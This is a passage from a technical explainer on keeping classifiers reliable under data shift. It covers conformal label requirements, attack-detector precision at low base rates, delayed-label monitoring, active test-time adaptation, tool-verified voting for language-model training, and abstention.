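The guarantee is also an average over cats. It doesn't mean that a set containing only "cat" is right 90% of the time, because such sets may come from dogs that the model confidently misclassifies as cats.

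When the data have shifted in an unknown way, the developer needs labels from the new setting. Han and colleagues calculate how many their method needs to cover 90% of the inputs in each of 60 classes, with 95% confidence that all 60 thresholds are valid. The highest finite threshold that $m$ labelled examples can support is their largest score. This is too low if all $m$ scores happen to fall below the true 90% point, which has a probability of $0.9^m$. The method allows each class a failure probability of $0.05/(2\times60)\approx0.0004$, so

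$$0.9^m\le0.0004\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\ge74 .$$

At 74 labels per class, there are 4,440 labels in total for the 60 classes. If a class has fewer than 74, the method has to include that class in every prediction set.

Even then, the sets are large. In a test on action recognition with 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary conformal thresholds, which used the same labels but don't guarantee that all classes are covered at once. With 149 labels per class, they were still 2.25 times as large. The ordinary thresholds needed about 42 new labels per class to cover the weakest tenth of classes as well as thresholds from the old labels did, so a few new labels can be worse than many old ones if the shift is moderate.

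Collecting the labels is harder when some classes are rare. If a class makes up one in 1,000 inputs, a developer who labels inputs at random needs about 74,000 labels to get 74 for that class. Han and colleagues simulated this with 345 classes, where the most common was ten times as frequent as the rarest. A random sample of about 31,400 labels would have been large enough if split evenly across the classes, but it left 59% of them without a usable threshold.

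### How often an alarm is right

Developers can also use old labels to set the threshold of an attack detector. Suppose they test it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and it flags 95% of the attacked images and 5% of the clean ones. In this test, 95% of its alarms are correct.

In use, attacks may be much rarer. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacked images and 99,900 clean ones. The detector flags 95 of the attacked images and 4,995 of the clean ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. In general, with a share $\pi$ of attacks, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

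$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real attacks to only 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 49%, so the false-alarm rate matters much more when attacks are rare. ROC-AUC, the usual measure for detectors, doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

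Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person spends one minute checking each alarm, finding the 95 attacks takes about 85 hours. If the system corrects every flagged image automatically, it alters 53 clean images for each attacked one.

The developers can estimate the false-alarm rate from clean images, but the detection rate holds only for attacks like those in the test, and they may not know what share of images are attacks. A shift in the images, such as one caused by a dirty lens, can also raise the false-alarm rate, for example from 5% to 10%.

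### Delayed labels and monitoring

Labels that arrive after the decision can show whether the model still works. If the owner picks 400 new inputs at random and has an expert label them, the share the model got right estimates its accuracy under any kind of shift. In the example with the unfamiliar dog breed, this estimate would be about 65%, give or take 5 points, which is precise enough to show that ATC's estimate of 75% is wrong.

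The labeled inputs have to be a random sample, but a lender's aren't, because it has labels only for the applicants it accepted. Accepting a small random share of the rejected applicants would provide the missing labels, but some of those loans would go bad.

The estimate also describes accuracy at the time the inputs arrived. If fraud labels take six weeks, a sudden drop in accuracy can go unnoticed for that long. Signals that don't need labels can give an earlier but less reliable warning. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that disagreement between models is a common choice for such monitoring.

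### Asking for a few labels

Active test-time adaptation uses new labels to correct the model while it is running. The model adapts to its unlabelled inputs, as in TENT, but an expert also provides the true labels for a few of them. Earlier methods used at least one label in every batch. WISE-ATTA, by Huzaifa and colleagues, also selects which batches get any labels.

Its budget is a share of the batches, each with 64 images, and it buys at most one label per batch. With a budget of half the batches, the method does the following:

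1. Count the confident predictions in the new batch, using the same entropy threshold as EATA and SAR.
2. Ask for a label if this count is in the top half of the counts from the last 250 batches. Relax this rule if the method has spent less than its budget so far, and tighten it if it has spent more.
3. In a selected batch, compare the model's predicted probabilities with those of a running average of its recent versions. Ask for the label of the image on which the two differ most.
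4. Use the label to train the model's final layer. Update the normalisation layers by lowering entropy, with or without a label.

Huzaifa and colleagues argue that a label is most useful when the model is mostly stable but its prediction for the chosen image is still changing. They found that choosing the most uncertain images worked worse, perhaps because many of these images are too ambiguous for a single label to help.

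The table shows error rates. The first two columns are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where the model either adapts to all 15 corruptions in a row or starts afresh for each. The last column gives a vision transformer's average error over artistic renditions, sketches and unusually difficult photographs. ETA is EATA without its protection against forgetting.

| | Labels per batch | Corruptions in a row | Fresh start for each | Natural shifts |
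|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 0 | 70.9% | 56.9% | 65.5% |
| ETA | 0 | 56.9% | 52.0% | 61.4% |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6% | 52.7% | 58.0% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% | 51.6% | 56.6% |

WISE-ATTA did slightly better than EATTA, the earlier method that uses one label per batch, with half as many labels. It used about 5,900 labels for the 750,000 corrupted images, or one for every 128. Choosing the batches by confidence accounted for only part of the gain. When WISE-ATTA spread the same number of labels evenly over the sequence of corruptions, its error rate was 54.9%.

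When the model was reset before each corruption, ETA had a lower error rate without labels than WISE-ATTA had with half a label per batch. Labels helped more when the model adapted to one corruption after another without a reset, probably because they stopped errors from accumulating.

The choice of baseline also affects how much a small number of labels seems to help. On sketches, labelling one batch in five took about 156 labels and reduced the vision transformer's error rate from 66.8% to 59.1%, but ETA reached 59.4% on the same sketches without any labels.

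At this budget, the updates without labels barely reduced the error rate. When Huzaifa and colleagues left the model unchanged on every batch without a label, the average error rate over two datasets and two models rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Skipping these updates saves computation and gives the model fewer chances to train on its own mistakes.

All these results assume that the expert answers immediately. When labels arrived 50 batches late, the vision transformer's error rate on sketches rose from 58.0% to 67.9%, which is worse than without any labels. With a delay of 200 batches, it was 93.0%. The ResNet-50's error rate rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%. The late labels were still correct, so the harm must come from how the method used them. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the model had changed too much since the request. The delay would not have made the labels any less useful for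 estimating past accuracy.

### Checks outside the model

For some tasks, an answer is much easier to check than to find. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of the model's confidence. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. Unit tests are a weaker check of the same kind.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such checks to majority-vote training, in which a language model learns from its own most common answer. For each of 64 sampled solutions, a second language model, the verifier, turns the calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts as verified and gets several votes instead of one.

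For example, suppose 30 solutions give the answer 12 and 15 solutions give the answer 15, with each verified solution counting as five votes and each unverified one as one. If four of the 30 are verified, the answer 12 gets $26+4\times5=46$ votes. If ten of the 15 are verified, the answer 15 gets $5+10\times5=55$ votes and wins, although half as many solutions support it.

| | Before training | Majority vote | With checks |
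|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 6.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 52.1% | 48.6% | 78.5% |

The checks improved on plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of mathematics problems, by 2.3 points on average. Many of the individual differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but one method would rarely win all 15 comparisons by chance.

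About half of the 5-point gain on AIME 2024 came from a second model's judgment rather than from outside the models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 18.3% when the verifier judged its solutions without running any code. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B served as its own verifier and ran code, it reached 16.7%.

The verifier also makes mistakes. It judged only about 73% of solutions correctly, which is why unverified solutions keep one vote. Discarding them worked less reliably, and a very weak verifier made the vote less stable than having no verifier. A program based on the solution's own reasoning can catch an arithmetic error, but if the solution starts from the wrong equation, the program may repeat the mistake.

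Changing the voting method can help as much on these problems. Lin and colleagues reached 19.5% on AIME 2024 with the same Llama model, using a method that tracks how often the majority answer changes and uses no outside checks. Both papers report 13.3% for plain voting, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though the set of problems is small.

The logic puzzles are a better example of an outside check. Each puzzle has two characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies. For example, if A says "B is a liar" and B says "A and I are different", then A must be the liar and B must be truthful. The verifier translates the puzzle and the proposed solution into logical constraints, and a solver checks whether they are consistent. Plain voting made the model worse at these puzzles, while training with the solver raised its accuracy by 26 points. If the translation is right,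 the solver can reject a wrong solution no matter how many samples agree on it.

Most questions, such as whether a skin lesion is benign or a summary is fair, have no solver that can confirm the answer. A competent person can review the answer instead, which provides a true label for that input. This takes time, so the owner usually has to choose which answers to send for review, often using a label-free signal. A mistake that the model makes with high confidence may then never reach a reviewer.

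### Declining to answer

If no outside check is available, a system can abstain, giving no answer when its signal looks bad. This prevents some errors but leaves some inputs unanswered. Suppose a classifier would be right on 750 of 1,000 inputs and abstains on the 250 with the lowest confidence. If 150 of those would have been errors, it answers the other 750 inputs with 86.7% accuracy (650 right) but withholds 100 right answers.

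Without labels, the owner can see that the system left 250 inputs unanswered, but not how many errors it avoided. If confidence were unrelated to correctness after a shift, those 250 inputs, a quarter of the total, would contain about 62 errors, and leaving them unanswered would not raise accuracy on the rest above 75%.

Abstention may also affect some people more than others. If a hospital installs a new scanner, a diagnosis system that abstains on unfamiliar images could leave most patients there without an answer, while patients elsewhere notice no change. An attacker can also alter images so that the system refuses to classify them. Passing the unanswered cases to doctors gets those patients a diagnosis only if the hospital has enough doctors to handle them.
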